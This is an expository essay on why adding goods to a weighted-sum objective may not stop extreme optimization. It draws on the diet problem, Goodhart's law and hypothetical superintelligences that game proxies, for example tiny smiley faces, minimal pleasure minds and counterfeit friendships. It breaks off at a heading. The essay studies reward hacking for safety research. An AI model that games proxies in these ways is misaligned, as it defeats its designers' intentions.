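# Why adding more goods to a weighted-sum objective may not prevent extreme optimization

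## How a weighted sum ends up favouring one good

Optimization is the search for the available option that scores highest on a stated objective. The optimizer may be a human planner, a piece of software or an AI system, and the score may measure anything quantifiable, such as profit or years of life. Writers on AI safety worry about what a very capable optimizer would do with an objective that contains a single good. An AI that maximizes only pleasure has no reason to spend resources on anything that yields less pleasure than they could produce elsewhere. Given enough power, it might bring about a world that almost everyone would reject, including most people who think pleasure is good.

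A designer might try to prevent extreme optimization by having the optimizer pursue many of the things people value, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. The optimizer needs a single score to compare its options, so the designer must also choose an *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the amounts of the different goods into that score. The simplest is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies the amount of each good by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights express how much a unit of one good matters relative to a unit of another.

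Adding more goods to a weighted sum can fail in two ways. The first is imbalance, where the optimizer puts everything into a single good and leaves the rest at zero, so a list of ten goods gives much the same result as a list of one. The second is gaming. An optimizer works on measured amounts, and each measure is a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for what people value. *Gaming a term* means raising the measured amount of a good without producing the good itself. Either failure can occur alone, since an optimizer can game every term of a balanced objective or produce a lopsided world from accurate measures. There are several good mathematical remedies for imbalance, but they do very little about gaming.

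### Three goods and a budget

An invented example shows how the imbalance arises. An optimizer has a budget of 100 to divide among three goods.

| Good | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Friendship | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The score is 1 × pleasure + 2 × knowledge + 3 × friendship. Whoever chose these weights cares most about friendship, since one unit of it counts as much as three units of pleasure. Yet the highest score comes from spending all the money on pleasure. That buys 100 units and scores 100, while spending it all on knowledge buys 25 units and scores 50, and spending it all on friendship buys 10 units and scores 30. As the last column of the table shows, each unit of money adds 1 to the score if spent on pleasure, 0.5 if spent on knowledge and 0.3 if spent on friendship. These figures stay the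 same however much pleasure has already been bought, so pleasure remains the best use of every unit of money, from the first to the hundredth.

An optimum of this kind, with everything in one good (or in as few as the constraints allow), is a *corner solution*. It depends on *compensation*, making up for a loss in one good with a gain in another. A weighted sum always permits compensation at a fixed rate, so three units of pleasure replace one unit of friendship, whether that friendship is one of many or the last one left. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to weighted-sum rewards for language models on these grounds in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They argue that adding up weighted rewards assumes that values are linear and mutually compensatory, so a high helpfulness score can mask a serious safety violation in the total.

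With constant costs, no choice of weights makes a mixture the single best purchase. If the designer raises the weight on knowledge from 2 to 3.9, the optimizer still buys only pleasure, and at 4.1 it switches to buying only knowledge. At exactly 4 the two goods tie, so an even split, a lopsided one and a purchase of only one good all score 100.

### Why the optimum sits at a corner

The result holds beyond this example. Every way of spending the whole budget is a blend of three extreme purchases: all pleasure, all knowledge, or all friendship. A blend's score is the average of the extremes' scores, weighted by the share of the budget spent on each good. For instance, spending half the money on pleasure and half on friendship gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so no blend can score higher than the best extreme.

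The amounts of the three goods can be treated as coordinates in space, where the affordable purchases fill a solid with flat faces. The corners of this solid, or *vertices*, are the extreme purchases and the purchase of nothing. The averaging argument works in any number of dimensions, for any bounded region with flat sides and any linear objective, meaning one that only multiplies amounts by constants and adds them. At least one vertex is always optimal. The branch of mathematics that studies such problems is called linear programming.

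Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, has the same structure, at least in its simplest form. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) considers environments with finitely many states and actions. It describes each policy (a rule for acting) by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable frequencies form a region with flat sides, and the expected reward is linear in them, so finding the best policy is a linear program. When a proxy reward differs from the true one by more than a critical amount, the trained policy "snaps to a different endpoint" of the region, much as the purchases above jump from all pleasure to all knowledge. But a vertex here is a policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and such a policy may well collect several goods. How many goods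 a vertex contains depends on the constraints, as a problem about food shows.

### The diet problem

In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler looked for the lowest cost of a diet with the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that nutritional studies accepted as adequate. He had retail prices for 77 foods and daily minimums for nine nutrients, including 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 75 milligrams of vitamin C. Cost is a weighted sum of the amounts of food, with prices as the weights. Stigler wanted to minimize this sum, but the vertex result holds for minimums as well as maximums.

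Stigler knew of no direct method for solving such a problem. He looked for combinations of foods that beat a single food in every respect, removed that food from the list, and then experimented with what remained. At August 1939 prices, his diet for a year cost $39.93 and used only 5 of the 77 foods: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

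Stigler's diet cost only 24 cents more than the true minimum of $39.69. In *The Diet Problem*, George Dantzig (1990) recalls that Stigler's data became the first large test of the simplex method, which Dantzig had developed to solve linear programs. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days finding the exact solution. It also has five foods, with beef liver in place of the evaporated milk.

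Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reproduces a table of how much of each nutrient a dollar bought in 1939, which helps explain why the diet contains these five foods. Of the 77 foods listed, wheat flour gave the most calories per dollar, navy beans the most protein and iron, spinach the most vitamin A, cabbage the most vitamin C and beef liver the most riboflavin. These figures correspond to the weight-over-cost column in the three-goods example, except that the diet has to meet several requirements instead of raising one total.

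The number of requirements also limits how many foods the diet can include. Smith (1961) notes in *The Diet Problem Revisited* that nine constraints restrict the diet to at most nine foods. This is because the problem has 77 dimensions, one for each food, and a vertex is a point where 77 of the boundary conditions hold exactly. There are 86 such conditions: nine nutrient minimums and 77 conditions that no food's amount can be negative. At most nine of the conditions that hold exactly can be nutrient minimums, so the amounts of at least 68 foods must be zero. Each added requirement can add one food to the answer, but it may not. When Smith looked for the lowest-calorie diet that met eight nutrient minimums, he got four foods: haddock, lettuce, turnip tops and wheat germ.

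The three-goods example behaves the same way. If the budget is the only constraint, the optimizer buys just one good. If the designer also requires at least 5 units of friendship, the optimizer spends 50 on those 5 units, spends the other 50 on pleasure and still buys no knowledge. If the designer then requires 5 units of knowledge as well, the optimizer buys 30 units of pleasure and 5 each of friendship and knowledge. Each requirement therefore adds variety, but only for one good and only in the amount the designer specified. Because people value a great many things, writing a complete list of requirements would be difficult.

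Stigler wrote of his diets, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." The low-cost diets that dieticians recommended at the time cost two or three times as much, which he attributed to their concern for palatability, variety and the prestige of various foods. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a blog post on the history of the problem, highlights his remark that a much more varied diet would have cost only slightly more than the minimum. In general, the best corner solution may score only slightly better than a far more attractive mixture, and an optimizer with no other term in its objective will still choose the corner every time. The solution can also change abruptly when prices change. By August 1944 beans and evaporated milk had become more expensive, and at the new prices Stigler's diet went from 285 pounds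 of beans to none.

### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer choose his meals. He describes setting a limit of 1,500 calories a day and using data on more than 500 foods. He had no interest in saving money, so his new objective was to maximize the feeling of being full. He measured this by the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it.

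On the first evening the computer produced a menu that his wife Anne thought odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so all of its weight counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water, found he had made brine, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that none was necessary, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which by his account is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. After he capped the bran, the menu stayed almost the same but replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses.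 Anne then borrowed some good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

The absurd menus have different causes. Vinegar was a case of gaming, because a faulty data entry overstated how filling it was and the error made it optimal. No person or program intended this. A search for the largest number will select an error if the error is large enough. The data on bouillon may have been accurate, but the model lacked a limit on salt so obvious that nobody had written it down. Molasses came from the geometry. A cap removes one vertex, and the optimum moves to the next best one, which may be nearly as strange.

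Conversable Economist takes the story as a lesson that computers, and now AI, solve the problem as people have stated it, so people need to keep judging the results and adding bounds. This worked for Dantzig, but under favourable conditions. He could read each menu before dinner, he could tell at a glance that it was wrong, and it had no effect until somebody cooked it.

### When the corner result fails

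When Dantzig presented linear programming to the Econometric Society in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling raised the main objection to this reasoning, that "the world is nonlinear". According to a 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir of Dantzig, the mathematician John von Neumann replied on his behalf that people can use the model if their application satisfies its axioms, and not otherwise. The corner result likewise requires the score to be linear in the goods and the goods to have constant costs, but in practice costs often rise.

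Suppose that output grows only as the square root of spending, so that 4 units of money buy 2 units of any good and 100 units of money buy 10. The weights stay at 1, 2 and 3. At the optimum, the last bit of money spent on each good must add the same amount to the score, since otherwise the optimizer would gain by moving money from one good to another. For a good with weight *w* and spending *s*, the extra score per unit of additional money is *w*/(2√*s*). Setting these equal across goods makes spending proportional to the square of the weight, a ratio of 1:4:9. Of the budget of 100, pleasure gets 7.1, knowledge 28.6 and friendship 64.3. The objective is still the same weighted sum, with no added requirement or cap. The money is spread across all three goods only because diminishing returns make the first small amount spent on a neglected good very productive.

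A defender of the weighted sum can fairly say that returns diminish in most of ordinary life. They diminish because something stays fixed while spending grows, such as the number of teachers, fields or laboratories. But an optimizer that can copy the whole working unit avoids this limit. Suppose a workshop costs 1 to open and yields the square root of what the optimizer spends on running it. A single workshop with a running budget of 99 yields a little under 10 units. Fifty workshops with a running budget of 1 each also cost 100 in all, but they yield 50 units. A hundred of them cost 200 and yield 100. Returns are now constant, at a cost of 2 per unit.

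If all three goods come from workshops that can be copied, the optimizer again puts everything into one good. Each good costs 2 per unit, so the optimizer chooses the one with the heaviest weight. It opens fifty friendship workshops and scores 150, whereas one workshop for each good would have given about 37. Friendship has replaced pleasure as the favoured good only because the costs are now equal. Copying does not always work. A particular person's attention is in fixed supply, and a second copy of a discovery adds nothing to knowledge, although a careless measure of knowledge may count it. How far a very powerful AI could overcome such limits by copying bears directly on the argument about superintelligence.

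Specialization sometimes raises the score even more than copying does. For example, two goods might have three feasible outcomes: 10 units of the first and none of the second, none of the first and 10 of the second, or 4 of each. All three lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes in which no good can increase without reducing another. With weights *a* and *b*, the outcomes score 10*a*, 10*b* and 4*a* + 4*b*. The larger of 10*a* and 10*b* is at least 5*a* + 5*b*, so the balanced outcome never scores highest when both weights are positive. Bao and colleagues state the general result that maximizing a weighted sum cannot recover policies in the non-convex regions of the frontier, the parts that dent inwards.

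### Other ways of combining the goods

If the designer cannot count on costs to rise, the remaining option is to change the aggregation rule. Each rule below is applied to the original example, with constant costs of 1, 4 and 10.

*Concave aggregation* is any rule under which each further unit of a good adds less to the score than the unit before. A standard choice is the sum of weighted logarithms, 1 × ln(pleasure) + 2 × ln(knowledge) + 3 × ln(friendship). An extra unit of a good then adds roughly its weight divided by the amount already there. The score is highest when the last bit of money spent on each good adds the same amount, which happens when spending is proportional to the weights. The optimizer therefore spends 16.7 on pleasure, 33.3 on knowledge and 50 on friendship, which buys 16.7, 8.3 and 5 units. A good's cost affects how many units the optimizer gets, but not the share of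 the budget it spends on that good. More of one good can still make up for less of another, but it takes more as the other good becomes scarce. For small changes from these amounts, pleasure makes up for lost friendship at a rate of 10 units to one. If friendship had fallen to a single unit and pleasure had stayed the same, the rate would be 50 to one.

For the diet problem, *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* also replaces the linear objective, using a measure of preference that depends on how often people eat each food and how much of it they eat. It maximizes this measure by nonlinear programming, subject to a budget and dietary constraints.

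The logarithmic rule also shows why careful tuning cannot fix the weighted sum. Suppose that people's values follow the logarithms, and that a designer correctly measures what one more unit of each good is worth to them at the best purchase. The values are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.6, which are in the same 1:4:10 ratio as the costs. Used as weights, they work well for judging small changes from the best purchase, but they can fail completely when an optimizer is free to make large ones. The weighted sum gives every way of spending the budget the same score, so the best purchase ties with 100 units of pleasure, and even a tiny error in one measurement can send the whole budget to one good.

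*Balance-rewarding aggregation* covers rules under which a low amount of one good drags down the whole score. One such rule multiplies the amounts together. If each amount is first raised to the power of its weight, the logarithm of the product is the sum of weighted logarithms, so the two rules lead to the same purchase. The minimum is stricter, since the score is the amount of whichever good is scarcest. One unit of each good costs 15 together, so the optimizer buys 6.7 units of each. Under this rule, no amount of pleasure makes up for a lack of friendship. The drawback is that a very expensive good can take up most of the budget. If a unit of friendship cost 1,000, the optimizer would spend 99.5 of its 100 on friendship and end up with about a tenth of a unit of each good, which is also an extreme result. The logarithmic rule would still spend half the budget on the other two goods.

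*Saturating aggregation* is a concave rule with a ceiling on how much each good can add to the score. Suppose the weighted sum counts at most 10 units of each good. The optimizer buys the goods in order of weight divided by cost, highest first. With a budget of 100, it spends 10 on 10 units of pleasure, 40 on 10 units of knowledge, and the remaining 50 on 5 units of friendship. With a budget of 1,000, it reaches all three ceilings after spending 150 and has no use for the other 850. Stopping there looks safe, at least while the optimizer is certain that it has reached the ceilings.

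With all of these rules, it matters where the diminishing returns apply. A designer might try to soften the objective by taking the logarithm of the whole weighted sum, ln(pleasure + 2 × knowledge + 3 × friendship). When outcomes are certain, this doesn't change the optimizer's choices. The logarithm rises whenever the total rises, so the option with the highest total also has the highest logarithm, and 100 units of pleasure still rank first. The logarithm changes only choices that involve gambles, where it makes the optimizer more cautious. If the options are a certain total of 50 and an even chance of 10 or 100, an optimizer that maximizes the expected total takes the gamble, because its average is 55, while one that maximizes the expected logarithm takes the certain 50.

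### A counterfeit that counts as friendship

So far the measures have been accurate. Now suppose the measure of friendship also counts something that isn't friendship, such as affectionate messages sent by a program. The budget is again 100. Each unit of real friendship takes 10 from it, while each unit of the substitute takes 0.1.

| Rule | Purchase with accurate measures (pleasure, knowledge, friendship) | Purchase when a counterfeit friendship costs 0.1 |
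|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100, 0, 0 | 1,000 counterfeits and nothing else |
| Weighted logarithms | 16.7, 8.3, 5 | 16.7, 8.3, 500 counterfeits |
| Minimum | 6.7 of each | 19.6, 19.6, 19.6 counterfeits |
| Ceiling of 10 per good | 10, 10, 5 | 10, 10, 10 counterfeits, with 49 left over |

Under the weighted sum, the optimizer moves to a new corner. The logarithmic rule keeps friendship's share of spending at 50 per cent, as it should, but the optimizer spends that whole share on counterfeits. Under the minimum rule, the recorded amounts of all the goods are perfectly balanced and almost three times as high as before, but none of the friendships are real. The ceiling limits the number of counterfeits to 10. The 49 units of budget left over would pay for nearly 5 real friendships, but the optimizer gains nothing by buying them because the friendship term is already at its maximum.

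This happens for the same reason that taking the logarithm of the total didn't help. The measure of friendship adds real and counterfeit units one for one, so the friendship term is itself a small weighted sum, and all the resources go to whichever kind is easier to produce. A concave function such as a logarithm, a ceiling or a minimum is applied after that addition, so it changes the split between terms but not what counts as satisfying a term. Only a better measure of friendship would change that.

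How often a flawed measure leads to harm depends on the flaw. Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random for several kinds of small simulated environment and varied how strongly they optimized the proxy. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization increased. The proxies were random blends rather than carefully designed, so the figure is weak evidence about any real system, but it suggests that the problem is neither rare nor inevitable.

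The counterfeit in the example is very cheap, but it doesn't have to be. Under the weighted sum, it displaces pleasure only if it costs less than 3. Under the logarithmic rule, it replaces real friendship at any price below 10, because that rule commits half the budget to whatever counts as friendship. At a price of 9.9, the optimizer gives up all 5 real friendships for 5.05 counterfeits.

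## Giving a superintelligence a list of goods

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the smartest humans at achieving goals in almost any setting. Writers on AI safety use the idea to test moral theories by asking what would happen if something with enormous power followed a theory exactly as stated. The theory here is an *objective list theory*, which holds that several things are good for people whether or not they want them. The goods on this list are pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement, each with a fixed weight. The superintelligence's objective is their weighted sum, and it carries out whichever plan it expects to score highest.

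A realistic list would be longer, like the philosopher William Frankena's, which includes life, health, happiness, truth and many other things. An online article, *complexity of value*, uses his list to argue that human values do not fit into a short computer program. The list has many items, and many of them seem to lack a simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. Writing down more goods deals with the number of items, but each new item also needs a definition.

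### The argument in four premises

The case against the list rests on four premises:

1. Returns are constant at large scale, so twice the resources produce twice as much of any good.
2. The weights never change, so the billionth unit of a good adds as much to the score as the first.
3. The objective defines each good by features that a program can check. Anything with those features counts as one unit, however small or strange it is.
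4. The search over designs is free. The optimizer can produce a good in any physically possible form, including forms that no person has imagined.

The first two premises lead to the same corner solution as the three-goods budget, where nearly everything goes to one good. The optimizer also needs energy, materials and protection, but it acquires these only to produce more of the favoured good.

The last two premises imply that the optimizer supplies each good in its smallest qualifying form, because anything beyond the required features uses extra resources. It supplies pleasure through the simplest mind that can feel it, knowledge through the shortest record that counts as a truth, friendship through two minimal minds exchanging whatever the definition requires, and achievement through the quickest task that counts as an accomplishment.

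This shrinking also affects which good dominates. In the invented figures below, all four goods take the same resources to produce in their familiar forms, but their definitions allow very different things to count.

| Good | Weight | Cost in its familiar form | Cost of the cheapest thing that qualifies | Weight divided by cheapest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
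| Friendship | 3 | 100 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 |

If the optimizer could use only the familiar forms of these goods, it would put everything into friendship, which has the heaviest weight. When it can search freely for other forms, it puts everything into knowledge, because storing a true sentence takes so few resources. It would choose friendship only if friendship's weight were above 10,000. Designers set weights by thinking about how people trade these goods off in everyday life, and they can't know in advance how much the optimizer will reduce the resources each good requires.

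Either conclusion can hold without the other, as with imbalance and gaming in general. Weighted logarithms would give friendship three-eighths of the budget here, but that share would still go to whatever form of friendship needs the fewest resources to qualify. Such a form of a good may still be genuine. For example, a tiny mind may really feel pleasure, and someone who thinks that pleasure matters equally wherever it occurs has no reason to prefer that a human feel it.

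### Tiny minds and tiny faces

The best-known version of this outcome involves a single good. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie" that has immense power and follows instructions literally. It will return in fifty years to receive a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. If the principles are those of hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

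The details depend on the definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that some brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations. An AI that maximized this gloss in humans might alter everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground felt wonderful. If pleasure meant any reward signal in any system, the AI might build trillions of tiny minds and maximize each one's signal.

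They infer from people's dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. This seems to invite a longer list of goods, but they do not test one. They name several theories that they lack the space to examine, including W. D. Ross's theory of several basic duties, and invite readers to apply the same test to them. Ross offered no formula for weighing his duties against each other, so a programmer would have to supply one. If the formula were a weighted sum, the four premises would lead to a world as lopsided as the hedonist's. It might even be the same world, if tiny pleasures added the most to the sum for the resources used.

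*Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, generalizes the point about form. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where people would see it as a very odd example of what they asked for, or not an example at all. The entry's main illustration starts from a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, quoted in *Magical Categories*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

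The faces are tiny because the score rises with their number. Halving a face's diameter without changing its shape lets the same amount of matter make eight times as many faces, so the optimizer shrinks them to the smallest size that still qualifies. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Size was unconstrained here because the objective included smiles but not their size.

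This reasoning holds for any score that always rises with the number of faces, even without constant returns or fixed weights. Scoring the logarithm of that number, for example, would leave the faces just as small. Arbital presents the problem as a hypothesis about advanced AI. The hypothesis assumes that an intelligent system will not automatically care about what its designers meant, and that what people value is too complex to write down in full. Arbital classes edge instantiation as a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, where an AI meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that defeats the designers' intentions. Perverse instantiation can also occur without an enormous number of copies.

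### Why a complete list is not enough

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives a different reason to include many goods in the objective. It argues that a future can lose almost all its worth if the AI that shapes it lacks just one part of human values. For instance, an AI might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not the discovery or the friend, and so create a mind full of satisfying illusions. Another might value discoveries but not experience, and fill the universe with research that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky says he is unsure whether that is possible. A third, lacking boredom, might repeat one excellent experience forever.

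These examples fit poorly with a weighted sum, in which enough of the other goods can make up for a missing one. If the loss of one good destroys the value of everything else, the true rule is closer to a product. Yudkowsky discusses what happens when the objective leaves something out, and does not discuss weights or costs. Other writers cite his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* for the smiley faces and for the point that a machine need not share human common sense, and it too concerns missing content. Ordinary measures also leave things out. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that test scores do not capture everything people care about in education.

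Arbital's possible remedies include something close to a complete list of goods. In "full coverage", the AI's objective includes every aspect of value that people care about. According to Arbital, such an AI would not sacrifice human freedom while maximizing safety, because it would also know and care about freedom.

That doesn't follow with a weighted sum. Including freedom means the AI loses points when it reduces freedom. But it will still eliminate freedom entirely if the resources that support it would produce more points elsewhere, and under constant returns, each unit of freedom lost subtracts the same number of points however little remains. Full coverage therefore requires an objective that lists every good and also makes people's last remaining freedoms far more valuable than the first few they lose. The essay *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* makes the related point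 that an AI could inherit complex values in full and still create a simple future.

### Improving the definitions

In the email thread *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky defended the smiley-face example to Hibbard as a case of a problem general to supervised learning and reinforcement. He added that one can always appeal to a different implementation without saying how it avoids the problem. Hibbard replied that a system unable to tell a human from a smiley fails trivially, and that such examples do not demonstrate a general problem. By then, Hibbard had also moved on from hard-wired recognition of facial expressions. His objection to the example is fair, since a competent designer would exclude molecular smileys, but it does not settle whether the problem is general.

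Arbital supports Yudkowsky's argument with the example of a magical apprentice who must fill a cauldron. The designer wants about four buckets of water, but the objective rewards more water, so the AI floods the building. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI builds other machines within that limit, and they flood the building. Each ban is likely to move the search to another extreme, much as Dantzig's caps on bouillon and bran did. Yudkowsky writes in *Fake Utility Functions* that a substitute for a person's whole morality would need "an infinite number of patches".

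That may be too pessimistic for some goods. A patch doesn't have to eliminate every possible fake to be useful, as long as it increases the resources needed to make the easiest one. Once every fake takes more resources to make than the real thing, the optimizer has no reason to produce fakes. But the designer must estimate those resources for an AI that knows more ways of making things than anyone else. Discovering a missing rule through failure would also mean accepting the damage, such as a flooded building in the cauldron example.

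Another difficulty with a weighted sum is that improving a good's definition makes that good less competitive. Suppose the designer in the four-goods example discovers the stored sentences and tightens the definition of knowledge so that only real understanding qualifies, and each unit of knowledge now takes 100 units of resources. Knowledge then yields 0.02 points per unit of resources, so the optimizer switches to trivial achievements, which yield 20 points per unit. If the designer fixes the definition of achievement too, the optimizer switches to tiny pleasures. Once three goods are well defined, all the resources go to the fourth, which has the worst definition. Weighted logarithms avoid this because each good keeps its share of the resources, and a better definition improves what that share produces.

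### Uncertain weights

A cautious designer might admit to not knowing the right weights and have the AI treat them as uncertain. The difficulty is that averages of weighted sums are weighted sums. If *x* stands for the amount of a good and *w* for its uncertain weight, the expected score of a plan with known amounts is

E[*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ] = E[*w*₁]*x*₁ + E[*w*₂]*x*₂ + …

An AI that thinks the weight on friendship is equally likely to be 1 or 9 behaves exactly like one that is certain it is 5. Uncertainty over entire objectives works the same way. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a design by Bostrom in which the AI assigns a probability to each of many possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and acts on their weighted average until it learns more. If every function is a weighted sum of the same goods, so is their average, and the optimum is again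 at a corner.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) shows how little uncertainty about the true goal can matter. "Goodharting" means pursuing a proxy so hard that the true goal suffers. In the paper's example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. One candidate reward function gives it a point for every turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns 50.1 per cent probability to the first and 49.9 per cent to the second. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because alternating would waste turns in the centre square, where neither function gives any points.

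The robot in Armstrong's post cannot find out which function is correct. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that an AI that can gather information should almost never settle for the most likely or the average reward. Suppose pleasure and knowledge each cost 1 per unit, the budget is 100, and the weights are either 1 and 3 or 3 and 1, with equal probability. If the AI spends the money now, it expects 200 points however it divides the money. If it can pay 10 to learn the weights, it can spend the remaining 90 at 3 points per unit and get 270. It therefore has a strong reason to ask people what they value before it acts, but once it has the answer, it spends all 90 on the good with the higher weight.

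While an AI is uncertain about the weights, caution about risk can lead it to buy a mixture of goods. Splitting the 100 evenly scores 200 under either set of weights, while spending it all on one good scores 100 or 300. An AI that maximizes the expected logarithm of the total prefers the certain 200. But it chooses the mixture only as a hedge, because the objective doesn't value variety itself. Once the AI learns the weights, it spends everything on the good with the higher weight.

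What the AI knows about the direction of its errors matters more. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an error. If each possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out and the AI maximizes the proxy. Suppose the AI also knows that maximizing the proxy would be worse, by the true objective, than some ordinary default plan. Then moving from the default to the proxy's maximum must lower the error term by more than it raises the proxy. The possible errors no longer cancel, so the AI does not blindly maximize the proxy.

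Armstrong says this knowledge is not enough to lead the AI to a good objective. One reason, according to a commenter on the post, is that the AI may find a different extreme plan that also scores highly on the proxy. The AI can't infer much about other plans from knowing that the top-scoring one is bad, unless it also knows how the proxy's errors on different plans are related.

### If our values really were linear

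Armstrong mainly argues that the robot is doing nothing wrong. Before anyone knows which reward function is more probable, supporters of both should want the robot to pick the more probable one and stick with it. Each function has an equal chance of being picked, and alternating would lose points for both sides. The supporter of the right square has grounds for complaint only after seeing the probabilities.

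This argument covers uncertainty about which of two functions is correct, and it applies less well to a list on which every item is good. The mathematics is the same in both cases, with probabilities acting as weights, but the cases differ morally. If friendship and knowledge both matter, a world without friendship has lost something real, even if friendship had a fair chance of being chosen.

His explanation of why people fear such outcomes applies to both. If our values were linear, he argues, the extreme outcome would be correct and we would have nothing to fear. But we do fear it, because we know that a universe with twice the friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. This fear is evidence that we believe in diminishing returns, even when we write down linear objectives. Someone who accepts the extreme outcome can still be consistent. A hedonist who welcomes a universe of tiny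 happy minds, for example, would find no fault with an AI that created one.

Armstrong concludes that people need not unduly fear these effects if four conditions hold:

1. The AI averages over the possible reward functions by probability, instead of betting everything on the likeliest one.
2. The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the AI does not mark it down for being complex.
3. The AI rescales the candidates so that they are comparable.
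4. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly.

The third condition deals with easily produced goods that attract all the effort. In the four-goods example, the designer could rescale each term so that spending the entire budget on that good is worth exactly its weight. Stored sentences would then lose their advantage, but with linear terms the optimizer would put everything into friendship instead. Producing a mixture requires the fourth condition. The second condition deals with definitions, since an AI cannot pursue real friendship if every candidate objective describes only an imitation. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to guarantee.

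To show how mild the diminishing returns can be, he makes another turn in a square worth 1/(log *n* + 1) instead of 1 after *n* turns there. With natural logarithms, this is about an eighth of a point after a thousand turns and a fifteenth after a million. Future rewards count for slightly less than present ones. The best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often, for any probabilities above zero.

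But "infinitely often" can still be very rare. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent confident in the left square. If we ignore discounting and the turns lost to travel, it is indifferent between the squares when the left one's reward per turn has fallen to a ninth of the right one's. By the time it has spent 10 turns on the right, it has spent about 3 trillion on the left. So diminishing returns keep both goods in existence, but the returns must fall much faster than this to keep the goods in reasonable proportion.

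How far a list of goods leads to an extreme also depends partly on whether the goods conflict. Armstrong adds two squares that each give 0.7 on one reward function and 0.5 on the other. The robot prefers the square that favours its likelier function, where its expected reward is 0.60, compared with 0.501 in the left square, and both functions gain something. In another version, the best square gives 1.5 points on the likelier function and −0.1 on the other, and the robot goes there at the other function's expense.

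### Blending simpler goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen proposes a more optimistic use for a list, which is to build a complex goal from many simple ones. He calls this *miktoteleology*, from Greek words for blending and goals. The AI would get several simple, concrete rewards, together with constraints on how they relate, and would try to make coherent sense of them all. If the intended goal is human happiness, the rewards might respond to smiles, laughter, spoken reports, dancing, brain scans and the absence of coercion. Petersen hopes that the AI would come to see a single phenomenon behind these signs and start to investigate it.

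Petersen illustrates how to weigh goals with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between posts at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. A weighted average is reasonable for Raiffa because he has only two options and neither is extreme. An optimizer that could design its own university would look for one that scored a million on a single item.

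Petersen sees the problem with trading goods at a fixed rate. He notes that if comfort can perfectly replace culture, the two are in effect a single value, and he wants the simple goals to stay distinct. So he suggests constraints such as a penalty that grows exponentially when one reward falls too far below a set level over some period. These would counter imbalance much as the balance-rewarding rules do.

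The blend's effect on counterfeits is less certain. Requiring many signs at once rules out molecular smileys, which neither laugh nor report anything. But if the signs make up the goal, the AI will look for the easiest thing to make that shows all of them, perhaps a small machine that smiles, laughs and dances. Petersen's hope depends on the AI treating the signs as evidence of something else that it wants. He says only that the AI "may be" forced towards this, and doesn't say when such an underlying phenomenon exists. He also raises what he calls the recipe problem, which is that nobody knows which simple values to combine or in what proportions, and with a superintelligence the first attempt may be the only one.

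### Giving up a complete ranking
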